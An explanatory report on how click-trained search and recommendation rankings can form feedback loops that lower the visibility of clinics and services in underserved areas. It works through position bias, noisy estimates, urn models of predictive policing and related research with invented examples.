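# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in search and recommendation, and the visibility of resources in underserved areas

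## What is a self-reinforcing visibility loop?

A self-reinforcing visibility loop is a cycle in search results or recommendations in which people rarely see an item, so they rarely click on it or visit it, and the lack of clicks and visits lowers its place in later results. The cycle can affect songs, products and job adverts. It is especially worrying for clinics, shops and news outlets in places that have few of them, because residents have few alternatives.

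Suppose a one-doctor clinic serves a farming valley an hour's drive from the nearest town. When someone in the valley searches a map app for a doctor, the app finds only one clinic nearby, so it fills out the list with practices in town that have dozens of reviews each. The valley clinic has only three and ranks fifth. Most people tap one of the first few names, and some who would have been happy with the local doctor drive to town and leave their reviews there. By the time the app next updates its scores, the town practices have gained clicks, visits and reviews, while the clinic has gained hardly any. Although nothing about the doctor has changed, the clinic slips to seventh, and fewer people scroll far enough to find it.

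The clinic is invented, but part of the cycle is documented. Google tells business owners that its local results depend mainly on relevance, distance and prominence, meaning how well known a place is. Prominence partly reflects how many websites link to a business and how many reviews it has: "More reviews and positive ratings can help your business's local ranking." In a separate note to owners, Google adds that a business slightly farther away may sometimes suit the searcher better. The role of clicks is less certain, since this guidance does not mention them and Google keeps the details of its algorithm confidential. Distance may also help the valley clinic, which could rank first with no reviews if its nearest rival is an hour away. The loop can therefore have the most effect where a town with better-reviewed clinics is nearby.

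### How ranking systems learn from behaviour

A ranking system, such as a search engine or a map search, orders results for a query. A recommender system picks items for a person who has typed no query, or only a loose one, as when an app suggests somewhere to eat. The two work similarly. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design for recommenders, in which a model computes a score, s(u, i, c), that estimates how useful item i would be to person u in context c, such as their location and the time of day. The system then lists the items from highest to lowest score.

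To produce sensible scores, the model needs examples of what people want. Few people fill in ratings, so most examples come from engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, visits, purchases or reviews. Engineers use engagement as a sign of quality or relevance, but it depends heavily on exposure, which is how often an item appears where people are likely to see it. A clinic on the third page of results has almost no exposure. People also tend to click higher-placed results whatever their quality, which is called position bias.

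A missing click may mean either that a person did not want the item or that they were never shown it, an ambiguity that De Pasquale and colleagues call exposure bias. The two cases look identical in the data unless the system also records what it displayed.

Businesses open and close and tastes change, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes outdated unless it is retrained. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes retraining as periodically training the model on newly generated data and redeploying it, indefinitely. The new data include behaviour that the system's earlier rankings influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, formalised predictions that influence the outcome they predict, and called them performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which predictions change the environment, and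 the changed environment supplies the data for the next model.

A prediction can influence outcomes in ways that make it more or less accurate. Hardt notes that recommendations can be self-fulfilling because users click on what the model ranks highly. Traffic predictions can turn out wrong because drivers crowd onto the recommended route. Retraining a model on data it has influenced therefore does not necessarily favour whoever is already ahead.

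Researchers usually call this problem popularity bias, but they use the term loosely. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found no single definition. Some researchers use the term for a lopsided dataset, and others use it for any emphasis on popular items. In this report, it means a system's tendency to show already popular items more than their relevance warrants. The definition includes relevance because a popular item may be better or cheaper than its rivals, in which case showing it often is not a fault.

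The bias can arise unintentionally. Many shopping sites suggest items that customers frequently buy together. Bestsellers appear in many baskets, so the software finds strong patterns among them but has trouble finding any for niche products. Its suggestions therefore lean towards bestsellers. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also cite a large field test on a North American retail site, where a recommender raised sales of niche items but raised those of popular items more, making overall sales less diverse. Similarly, a clinic could gain clicks every year and still lose rank if the practices in town gained them faster.

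### What makes an area underserved

An underserved area is a place with few providers of a service relative to the need for it. Need is the number of people who would benefit from the service, whether or not they search for it. Need has to be kept separate from engagement, because someone who has given up looking for a doctor still needs one but doesn't appear in a click log.

In the United States, a federal agency called the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) designates health care shortage areas. PolicyMap's *Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA)* lists the three basic criteria as the ratio of population to providers, the share of people in poverty, and the travel time to the nearest care outside the area. The threshold for primary care is 3,500 people per provider, or 3,000 in high-need communities, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026). KFF's *Primary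 Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* counts 8,467 designations at the end of 2025, covering 92.3 million people, with about 48% of the need met. The count is still changing, and in 2026 HRSA gave state offices more time to review some designations it had proposed to withdraw. Rural Health Research Gateway's *Examining Rural Population Characteristics and Access to Care in 2022* (2026) found that primary care shortages are more common in rural areas, but they also occur in cities. KFF counts about 287,000 people in shortage areas in the District of Columbia.

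A ranking system may also have little data on places like these. *Disparities by Race and Urbanicity in Online Health Care Facility Reviews* (Sehgal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) covers 1.4 million Yelp reviews of 151,307 US health facilities, written between 2014 and 2023. Of these facilities, 93.3% were urban. The median facility had three reviews, so a single bad one could sharply lower its average rating. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* found reviewed facilities that met its criteria in only 1,301 of 3,142 counties. The death rate was higher in the counties without them, at 853 per 100,000 people compared with 781 in the others.

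The pattern is weaker in Germany. Cittadino and Steinhäuser (2025), in *Online reviews in primary care*, counted Google reviews of general practices in four regions. Practices averaged 18.5 and 22.6 reviews in the two rural regions and 28.9 and 24.3 in the cities of Lübeck and Dresden. The gap is modest, and they report no significance test for it. Rural Germany is also seldom remote. The difference in website listings was larger, with only 27% of practices in one of the rural regions listing a website, against about half elsewhere. None of these counts is evidence of a loop, because a practice with few patients will collect few reviews under any ranking system.

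### O'Neil's models that "define their own reality"

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil did much to shape the popular version of the worry that a model can create the evidence that supports its own conclusions. In *Weapons of math destruction*, O'Neil (2016) wrote of a class of harmful models: "They define their own reality and use it to justify their results."

O'Neil's first example is the public school system of Washington, D.C. The district adopted a "value-added" model, which compared pupils' test results with predicted results and attributed the difference to the teacher. After the 2009–10 school year it fired the teachers who scored in the bottom 2%, and a year later it fired another 206. One of the 206 was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and from parents, whose value-added score made up half of her evaluation. O'Neil objects that a class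 of 25 or 30 pupils is far too small a sample to judge a teacher by. Her deeper objection is that the district could not find out whether it had been wrong. It had labelled 206 teachers as failures and fired them, and the firings then looked like proof that the model worked. Wysocki had a new job in Virginia within days, but her work there could not correct her score.

Mathematica, the research firm that built the model, disputes much of this. It points out that classroom observations and other measures made up the other half of the evaluation, that the district later cut the model's weight to 35%, and that only about a fifth of teachers received a value-added score. It also argues that the other measures were themselves a form of feedback, since district leaders would have noticed if the scores had consistently disagreed with them. This is a fair correction to the idea that the model alone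 decided who was fired, but it does less to answer the complaint about errors. Wysocki lost her job even though she had glowing reviews on file alongside her dismal score.

O'Neil's account of US college rankings comes closer to a visibility loop. *U.S. News & World Report* published its first data-driven ranking in 1988. O'Neil argues that as the list became a national standard, a poor ranking damaged a college's reputation, strong students and professors avoided it, alumni gave less, and the college fell further. Texas Christian University, one of her examples, escaped the loop. It had slid to 113th by 2008, raised $434 million, spent heavily on its campus and football team, and reached 76th in 2015. The publisher can also weaken such a loop by changing its formula. Rockefeller Institute's *College Rankings* reports that the formula has steadily given less weight to reputation and no longer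 includes acceptance rates.

The college loop harms the college itself, which loses students, staff and money. The valley clinic may at first decline only in the software's records, while its care stays as good as before. If the clinic eventually loses so many patients that it has to close, the damage becomes real, and a map that omits the clinic becomes accurate.

A further difference is that the teacher model, by O'Neil's account, received no feedback about its errors. A ranking system receives feedback constantly, but its own ranking filters that feedback. O'Neil presents online retail as a healthy contrast, because if Amazon began recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would plummet and someone would adjust the algorithm. That kind of correction misses good items that people don't see, because people react only to what the ranking shows them. The nearest parallel in her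 book is a remark about employers who screen applicants by credit score and never learn how many good workers they turned away. Hardt lists predictive policing as another field with data feedback loops.

Applying O'Neil's idea to scarce local resources therefore extends it. Her point about evidence that never becomes available is applied to a setting where, at least in the Amazon example, she treats feedback as working.

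### Three claims that people run together

A complaint that search "fails" underserved areas can mean at least three things, and each would call for a different remedy.

The term "self-reinforcing visibility loop" may mean only that search results reflect a scarcity of resources. If a valley has one clinic, a search finds one clinic. The results are accurate in that case, and the remedy is more doctors.

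Or it may mean that results exaggerate scarcity. Suppose the valley clinic would be the best choice for 20 of every 100 people who search, but it appears near the top for only five of them. To the other 15, the valley seems to have less care than it does. Missing websites, thin reviews or the format of a ranked list could cause this even if the software learns nothing from users. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate score does not guarantee a fair share of exposure, because attention concentrates at the top and small differences in score can become large differences in visibility. The clinic's visibility could stay this low for a decade even if nobody updated the software. The remedy would be a different scoring rule or layout.

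The process is a loop only if the exaggeration grows through learning. In a loop, the clinic appears near the top for five people in 100 this year, three the next and one the year after, because each round of retraining uses behaviour that the previous ranking shaped. The numbers could also fall because a new practice opened in town or the clinic cut its hours, so the test for a loop is to compare the system with a trained-once control, a copy that never retrains. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, ran that comparison in simulated cities.

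Audits, in which outsiders send a system queries and record the answers, have documented worse results in underserved areas. A single audit covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the gap is widening or why. The claim that the gap widens so far rests mainly on theory and simulation. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found the same imbalance in research on popularity bias generally, where studies with users and field tests are very rare.

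Not all theoretical results point to a downward spiral. Hardt proved that if part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as an item's real quality, then suitably adjusted retraining converges on that part, even when the model's own influence is much larger. This is encouraging for a good clinic with a steady flow of patients, but less so for the clinic in the valley, because the proof applies to whole populations rather than small samples and assumes that no type of item ever disappears from the data completely.

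## How does a shortage of results turn into a lower rank?

A listing near the bottom of a page gets few clicks partly because few people look that far down. If a ranking system counts clicks without allowing for this, it will underestimate how useful the listing is. This error can happen anywhere, but it is harder to correct where few people search, because enough new clicks can take months or years to arrive.

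### Clicks depend on where people look

Much of the research on clicks starts from a simple model known as the examination hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) credits to a researcher named Richardson. In this model, a person clicks on a result if they look at it and it appeals to them, and otherwise they don't. If the two events are independent at any given position, then:

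chance of a click = chance that the person looks at the position × chance that the item appeals once seen

The first factor is position bias, which *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) defines as the probability that a user observes an item at a given position. The second factor is appeal, which a ranking system would ideally sort by.

In an invented example, people in the valley search for a doctor 100 times a month. A national directory of doctors ranks first and the local clinic ranks fifth.

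| Listing | Position | Searchers who look | Appeal once seen | Clicks | Clicks per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National directory | 1 | 70 of 100 | 0.4 | 28 | 0.4 |
| Local clinic | 5 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

If the system ranks by raw clicks, the directory scores more than five times as high as the clinic, and the clinic stays fifth even though people who see it are more likely to want it. Dividing each result's clicks by the number of times people looked at it puts the clinic ahead of the directory.

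The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The clinic will get fewer raw clicks than the directory whenever its position gets less than 80% as many looks, because the directory is 80% as appealing. *Position bias in features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) simulates a gentler decline, chosen to resemble measurements from large search engines, in which fifth place gets about 45% as many looks as first. On that curve the clinic would get about 16 clicks, still well short of the directory's 28.

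Two equally appealing items can also look unequal when one is seen less often. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine-learning researcher who has a 90% chance of coming across any given paper in their own field and a 60% chance for a physics paper. The researcher would cite 80% of the papers they see from either field. The citation rates are therefore 72% and 48%, and a model trained on these data would rate physics papers as less relevant.

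Thumbtack, an online marketplace for plumbers, house cleaners and other local professionals, has described the same risk. Its ranking models use each professional's past contact rate, which is the share of their appearances in search results that led the customer to contact them. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, explains that these rates are valuable because they reflect things the company cannot easily measure. But someone who always appears first will almost certainly get more contacts than an equally good competitor who always appears fifteenth. Demsyn-Jones warns that rankings could be "self-perpetuating" if they gave much weight to contact rates that had not been adjusted for position.

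Thumbtack was already adjusting for position at the time, so this was a warning rather than an observation. Its early adjustment in fact gave low-ranked professionals too much credit. The company had estimated how often people looked at each position from how often they contacted the professionals listed there. Better professionals tended to rank higher, so this method exaggerated position bias. A randomised test later produced better estimates.

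Retraining carries position bias over from one model to the next. Dzhoha and colleagues at the online retailer Zalando tried to reduce this carryover by training a model to separate an item's position from its relevance. In a test on live traffic, the average popularity of the first six items fell by 5.7%, with no significant change in customer engagement. This suggests that position had contributed to the popularity of the top items, though perhaps not much.

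The examination model assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result, but some people may click on the top result because they trust the ranking. People also don't always work down the list in order. Among Thumbtack customers who contacted exactly two professionals from one list, about 30% contacted the lower-ranked one first. People may also search harder for some things than for others, so *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis* lets position bias vary by query. Someone in the valley who finds four distant practices at the top of the list might well keep scrolling. If 20% of searchers looked as far as the clinic in fifth place and the system assumed 10%, its correction would make the clinic look twice as appealing as it is.

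### Few searches make the estimate noisy

Dividing clicks by looks removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. With ten looks and a true appeal of 0.5, the standard error of the clinic's estimated appeal is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16, which is larger than its real advantage of 0.1 over the directory. In about 17% of months, three or fewer of the ten people who look will click, so the clinic will seem worse than the directory.

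Suppose a clinic in a city has the same position and appeal, but its query gets 100 times the traffic. The clinic gets 1,000 looks a month, and the standard error falls to 0.016. An advantage of 0.1 is then more than six standard errors, so the system would almost certainly detect it.

The figure of 0.16 is also often too low, because it is correct only if the system records exactly who looked. Often the system has only the number of searches, 100, and an estimate that about a tenth of people look at fifth place. The number who actually look varies from month to month, which raises the standard error to about 0.22.

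Demsyn-Jones's 2024 paper gives the general rule that, for a listing that always appears in one position, the variance of the corrected rate equals the variance of the raw click rate divided by the square of the chance that a searcher looks at that position. At fifth place in the example, the correction multiplies the variance by 100. In the paper's simulations, ranking by raw click rates sometimes produced more clicks than ranking by corrected rates when there were few data. The set-up somewhat favored raw rates because the starting order was already good and listings changed position between searches. Even so, an engineer could reasonably choose raw rates for queries with little traffic, which would keep the valley clinic in fifth place.

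Noise matters more when the system acts on it. Suppose the system demotes any listing that draws two clicks or fewer from ten looks. The clinic, whose true rate is five in ten, has about a 5.5% chance of being demoted in a given month, or about 12% if the number of looks also varies. Even at the lower figure, it has a 49% chance of at least one such month in a year if the system judges each month on its own. The city clinic would have to draw 200 clicks or fewer from 1,000 looks, which will practically never happen.

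After the drop, data arrive much more slowly. If the clinic falls to a position that only 0.5% of searchers look at, it gets one look every two months, so ten more looks take 20 months. The city clinic would get ten looks in the same position in about six days.

Correcting for position helps little by this stage. In about 78% of months the clinic will get no clicks, and its corrected score will be zero. In any month when one person clicks, the score will be 2, which is impossible for a probability. The same arithmetic can move a poor listing to the top of the page after one lucky click, a problem that Demsyn-Jones also raises.

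Real systems can judge a clinic on more than ten views, by combining several months of clicks or using information such as distance and opening hours. These methods make a mistaken drop in rank less likely, but they don't bring more people to the bottom of the page once a clinic has dropped there.

### Bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Good and bad luck don't even out, because the system collects more data about clinics it overrates than about those it underrates. An unusually good month might lift the clinic to second place, where many more people see it and its estimated appeal soon falls back towards the truth. After an unusually bad month, it drops down the list, where few people see it, so the low estimate stays.

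Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but the learner also spends longer on options that really are poor.

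Early work on the effect assumed that a learner avoids an option completely after a bad experience. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, later proved that the bias remains even if a bad start only leads to a smaller sample. This result fits ranking better because people still occasionally look at a demoted listing.

In Denrell's illustration, a learner tries an option twice. The results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Although the learner gives every result equal weight in the final average, the expected value of that average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average that is too low.

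This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. Suppose the first two results average +1. Ten more results, averaging about zero, lower the overall average to about 1/6. If the first two results instead average −1 and only one more follows, also expected to be about zero, the overall average rises only to about −2/3. The bias also grows in proportion to the spread of the results, so it is largest where outcomes vary most.

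Bayesian learning solves only part of the problem. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior expectation and gives small samples less weight, and is right on average across many options. But under the standard assumption that results and expectations are normally distributed, most such learners still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

Denrell notes that the bias in simple averages eventually disappears as samples accumulate. How long that takes depends on traffic. At the bottom of the page, the city clinic collects about as much evidence in a week as the valley clinic does in 20 months, and by then the valley clinic may have lost the patients it needed to stay open.

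Reviews can follow the same pattern. If people avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, bad reviews persist longer than good ones. A bad review from one early patient could have a lasting effect on a clinic with few reviews.

A system can avoid some of this by keeping track of what it has shown. *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2019) simulated a recommender that offered a user two of five options at a time. In one test it withheld the better options for the first 100 choices. A model that ignored which options the user had seen kept overrating the ones it had shown most, while a model that accounted for this did not mark the hidden options down and eventually learned to offer the best two. However, the simulation had no position bias, and it ran for 10,000 choices, which would take the valley more than eight years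 to supply at 100 searches a month.

### When a whole group is short of data

When one clinic has too few clicks, the system can borrow evidence from similar clinics. This works if there are many of them, but if they are all small and rural, the system may have little evidence about any of them.

In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) studied this problem in a model of hiring. Firms hire workers one at a time. They have no prejudice, want only the most skilled candidate, and share records of everyone hired so far. They use these records to estimate how a candidate's visible characteristics, such as exam scores and reference letters, predict skill. They do this separately for each group, because the same letter may mean different things depending on where it comes from. The groups are in fact equally skilled.

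The first few workers from the smaller group may do badly by chance. Firms then underestimate later candidates from that group and hire others instead, so they get no new evidence to correct the mistake. Komiyama and Noda call the extreme case, in which no firm ever hires from the group again, "perpetual underestimation".

Whether this happens depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. When one candidate from each group applies for every job, the problem corrects itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that a firm hires the minority candidate despite the low estimate and learns from the result. Over N hires, the total skill lost through wrong choices grows roughly as √N, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

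When the majority sends many candidates, at least one nearly always looks good enough to win. Komiyama and Noda proved that with one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates per job, where N is the number of hires, the chance of perpetual underestimation stays substantial and the expected loss grows almost in proportion to N. For 1,000 hires, log₂N is about ten. They also simulated hiring with two minority candidates and between two and 100 majority candidates per job, running 4,000 simulations for each of several group sizes. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more common as the majority grew.

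In the valley, the local clinic is the minority candidate and the practices in town are the majority. Being outnumbered is a second effect of scarcity, separate from the shortage of searchers. Even with heavy traffic, a lone clinic competing against a dozen town practices will seldom appear in a list where all the others look weak.

Unlike a firm, which learns only about the person it hires, a search company shows several listings at once and gets some evidence even about the one in fifth place. Complete and permanent neglect is therefore less likely than in the hiring model. The company might also use one model for all areas, which would let it draw on city data when ranking the valley clinic. It would then need to interpret the data differently by area, since a review count that is low for a city clinic, such as three, may be respectable in a valley.

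Komiyama and Noda found that, in their model, a temporary subsidy for hiring from groups with little data is enough to prevent lasting underestimation of those groups. The subsidy ends once firms have learned enough, and it keeps losses low at a small total cost. Requiring firms to interview at least one candidate from each group also prevents lasting underestimation, but a permanent requirement can push stronger majority candidates off the shortlist.

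*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a related theory, by Che, Kim and Zhong, that is closer to online ranking. When users learn from ratings and recommendations, a market can settle into a "learning trap", where people discover little about the quality of a group they already disfavour. These are theoretical models, and applying them to clinics is an extrapolation.

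### What lowers engagement before any ranking

In practice, the valley clinic may start with less appeal and a poorer listing than a city clinic, though the example so far has treated the two as equal in both.

Reviews are one reason. *Reviews in motion* (Amos, Maio and Mittal, 2022) sampled about 2,800 US businesses on Yelp across areas of different population density, and a similar number across areas of different income. Businesses in sparse areas and in poor areas had fewer reviews, and the gap was wider for income than for density. Businesses in richer areas may have been on Yelp for longer, since the median business's oldest review was 30% older in the richest areas than in the poorest. Yelp also uses software to filter reviews, and those it doesn't recommend don't count toward a business's rating. At the median business, 80% of reviews passed the filter in the least dense areas, compared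 with 86% in the densest.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Amos and colleagues cite a study of medical reviews that found no strong link between urban or suburban living and how often people write them, and a study of restaurants that found only a small effect of density. Other online activity does seem less common in rural areas. *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) reports that Hecht and Stephens found fewer tweets, check-ins and location-tagged photos per person there. Because the comparison is per person, small populations alone do not explain the difference.

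An incomplete listing can keep a clinic out of search results. Google tells business owners that complete and accurate information makes a business more likely to appear in local results, and that inaccurate information may keep it out of relevant searches. The details that matter include the address, opening hours and business category. Missing opening hours can also put off people who do see the listing, because few will drive 40 minutes to a clinic that may be closed.

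Distance lowers appeal, often for good reason. If someone lives an hour from the clinic and ten minutes from another doctor, ranking the clinic lower for that person is correct. The ranking goes wrong when the system averages over everyone. Suppose half the people who see the clinic live nearby and 80% of them want it, while only 20% of the others do. Its average appeal is 0.5, which is too low for its neighbours and too high for everyone else. A system that uses each searcher's location can avoid this mistake if it has enough clicks from each place to detect the difference.

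Finally, people who get poor results may stop searching. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates a classifier that serves two groups, each starting with 1,000 users, who are more likely to leave when the classifier makes mistakes about them. At first, accuracy is similarly high for both groups, but random fluctuations then leave the classifier with slightly fewer examples from one. Retraining to minimise the average error favours the larger group, so more users leave the smaller one, and after 500 rounds almost no data from the smaller group remain. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that a group can vanish from a system in this way if decisions favour a group more as its share of users grows and less as it shrinks.

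If some residents of the valley gave up on the app and asked their neighbours instead, they would still need a doctor just as much, but searches might fall from 100 a month to 60. The clinic in fifth place would then get six looks a month instead of ten, making the estimate of its appeal even noisier.

### When being scarce helps

Scarcity can also push a listing up. In *The Few-get-richer*, Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) modelled a search engine that ranks items by popularity, with two classes of item, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sites. Some users prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest have no preference. If only three of 20 sites lean left, the users who want left-leaning news concentrate their clicks on those three. The three sites rise in the ranking and then attract users who click on whatever is near the top. They can end up with more clicks between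 them than 17 left-leaning sites would have had. The effect persisted in simulations even when seven times as many users preferred the more numerous class.

By the same logic, a valley's only clinic could collect every click from people who insist on a local doctor, while the town practices share the remaining clicks. But in this model everyone clicks on something, and people with a strong preference find their item even if it is ranked last. In the examination model, by contrast, 90% of searchers never look at the fifth result, whatever they want. Scarcity will therefore help the clinic only if people who want a nearby doctor scroll far enough to find it or include the valley's name in their search.

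## When does the loop run away, and when does it correct itself?

The valley clinic's visibility levels off if each drop is smaller than the one before. If the drops stay the same size or grow, the clinic eventually becomes practically invisible.

### Loop strength

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% drop in the clinic's exposure reduces its clicks by 1%, an elasticity of 1, and a 1% drop in clicks reduces its exposure at the next retraining by 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities, 0.5.

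Now suppose the clinic gets 100 clicks a year and the loop strength is 0.5. Its opening hours disappear from the listing, and 10% of the people who would have clicked no longer do, so clicks fall to 90. At the next retraining, the system cuts the clinic's exposure by about 5%, and clicks fall to about 85. Each later cut is about half as large as the one before, and clicks settle at 81, a total loss of 19%. With a loop strength of 0.8, the clinic would eventually lose about 41% of its clicks because of the same missing hours. For any strength L below 1, clicks settle at 100 × 0.9^(1/(1 − L)).

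| Loop strength | Clicks at first | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 70 | 62 | 59 |
| 1 | 90 | 59 | 35 | Keeps falling |
| 1.2 | 90 | 46 | 6 | Keeps falling |

This example assumes that the opening hours stay missing. If the loss were temporary, such as one slow month, the clinic would recover fully at a strength below 1, stay 10% down at exactly 1, and start to collapse above 1.

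The feedback in a real ranking has no single fixed strength, because positions change in steps. A 10% loss of clicks may leave the clinic in fifth place, with no effect on its exposure, or drop it behind a close competitor. A clinic whose score is well below the one above it and well above the one below it can keep its position for years, even while clinics with closer scores constantly change places.

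The same threshold appears in a simpler mathematical model. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, Oliveira (2018) studied balls that drop one at a time into bins, where a bin holding x balls receives the next one with a probability proportional to x^p. The exponent p represents loop strength. When p is below 1, the bins end up with equal shares. At exactly 1, each bin keeps a lasting share whose size depends on chance. Above 1, a single bin eventually receives every new ball.

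Unlike these bins, clinics differ in quality. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) models a market in which products differ in quality too. People choose which product to try partly by its position and popularity, then decide whether to buy it. If popularity has a less than proportional effect and the order of the list is fixed, market shares settle at levels that reflect quality. If the effect is proportional and the system ranks by quality, the best product takes the whole market. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) also proves this second result.

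A runaway loop can therefore favour the better option. If the valley clinic were the best choice and the system had identified it as the best, the loop would raise the clinic's ranking. But the best clinic is hard to identify from ten looks a month, and ranking by popularity instead can make the outcome unpredictable.

### An urn model of police patrols

A proof about police patrols shows how a loop behaves at a strength of exactly 1. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers add to those records mainly in the places they visit, so each prediction affects the data used for the next one.

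Their simplest model has two areas, one officer, and an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the model draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the model adds another ball of that colour. The officer finds crime at the area's true rate, so prejudice plays no part.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits is drawn at random from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Starting with more balls keeps the outcome closer to the initial split, but further visits do not correct the split to reflect the equal crime rates.

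The model does not reveal when two areas have equal crime rates, and it greatly exaggerates small differences. If the rates are 10% and 11%, a proportional split would send the officer to the higher-crime area on 52% of days, but in the model that area's share approaches 100%. Suppose it already receives 60% of visits. It then adds an average of 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 balls to the urn each day, while the other area adds 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040, so it supplies 62% of the new balls. Its share of new balls is always slightly larger than its share of the urn, so its lead keeps growing.

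Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. They compared the area with the most records, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had seven. Estimated drug use in the second area was 64% as high as in the first, so the records greatly understated drug use there. Splitting patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first area. When the model learned only from what officers found, the first area ended up with all the patrols.

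Reports from residents weaken the loop because they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives these long-run results:

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of visits to the higher-crime area |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Even a small amount of outside evidence keeps the loop from running away completely, though some error remains unless the model leaves out the crimes the officer discovers. The formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

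They therefore proposed filtering the inputs. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. The urn then converges on the true ratio of crime rates. The filter needs no access to the prediction software, so they also tested it on PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated year-long runs. PredPol's predictions varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct ratio with it, though they were still noisy.

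### From patrols to search results

Each part of the urn model has a rough counterpart in a search for a doctor.

| Patrols | Search |
|---|---|
| A recorded crime | A recorded click |
| Choosing where to send the officer | Choosing which listing to put first |
| The area's crime rate | The listing's appeal once seen |
| Reports from residents | Evidence that does not depend on rank, such as patient numbers or referrals |
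| Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas | Giving less weight to clicks from prominent positions |

Reviews are less independent of the app's ranking than residents' reports, because some reviewers found the clinic through the app. A low rank therefore reduces the number of reviews as well as clicks. Referrals from other doctors are closer to independent evidence.

The filter is a cruder version of dividing clicks by looks, and it also works poorly when there is little data. When visits are split 99 to 1 between two areas with equal crime rates, the filter discards about 98% of the discoveries. A busy city query would still have enough clicks after a loss that large, but a valley query with 33 clicks a month would not.

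The analogy is imperfect. An officer can visit only one area at a time, whereas a results page shows several listings at once. The valley clinic therefore still gets some views in fifth place, which makes its loop weaker than the urn's. But the urn chooses at random in proportion to past records, while a typical ranking always puts the highest score first, so a tiny lead can bring a large and constant advantage in exposure.

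Policing and search also have different goals. Ensign and colleagues wanted each area's share of police to match its share of crime. Search has no such target. If everyone in the valley preferred the same town practice, it should come first in every search. The loop does more harm when preferences are divided. If 55 of every 100 searchers prefer the town practice and 45 the local clinic, a list that always hides the clinic keeps almost half of them from seeing their first choice.

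Finally, the two police areas compete for the same officer, whereas the valley clinic competes only with the practices that appear in the same results. A loop within those results can shift patients from the valley to the town, but it would not by itself shift them to a region whose practices never appear in the same results as the clinic.

### Proofs about recommenders

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a recommender could push a person's tastes to an extreme. In their simulations, people become more interested in an item each time they click on it, and less interested each time they see it and don't click. They call the process degenerate if interest drifts without limit from its starting point, and they proved that under mild conditions this happens with any item the system keeps showing forever. In the simplest version,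 each round multiplies a person's interest by a positive number and adds a constant. The threshold is 1, as it is for loop strength: interest settles if the multiplier is below 1, and normally grows exponentially if it is above 1.

The result is about what a person likes, so it does not prove that a clinic will lose rank. It is more relevant to choosing remedies. One remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing uncertain or little-seen items to learn how good they are. A map app might explore by occasionally moving the valley clinic to the top of the list.

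Exploration usually slowed the drift in tastes, but not always. In a simulation with 100 items, Jiang and colleagues added random noise to a recommender that already knew the person's interests exactly. A little noise sped up the drift because it uncovered items that could become more addictive than those the system had been showing. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

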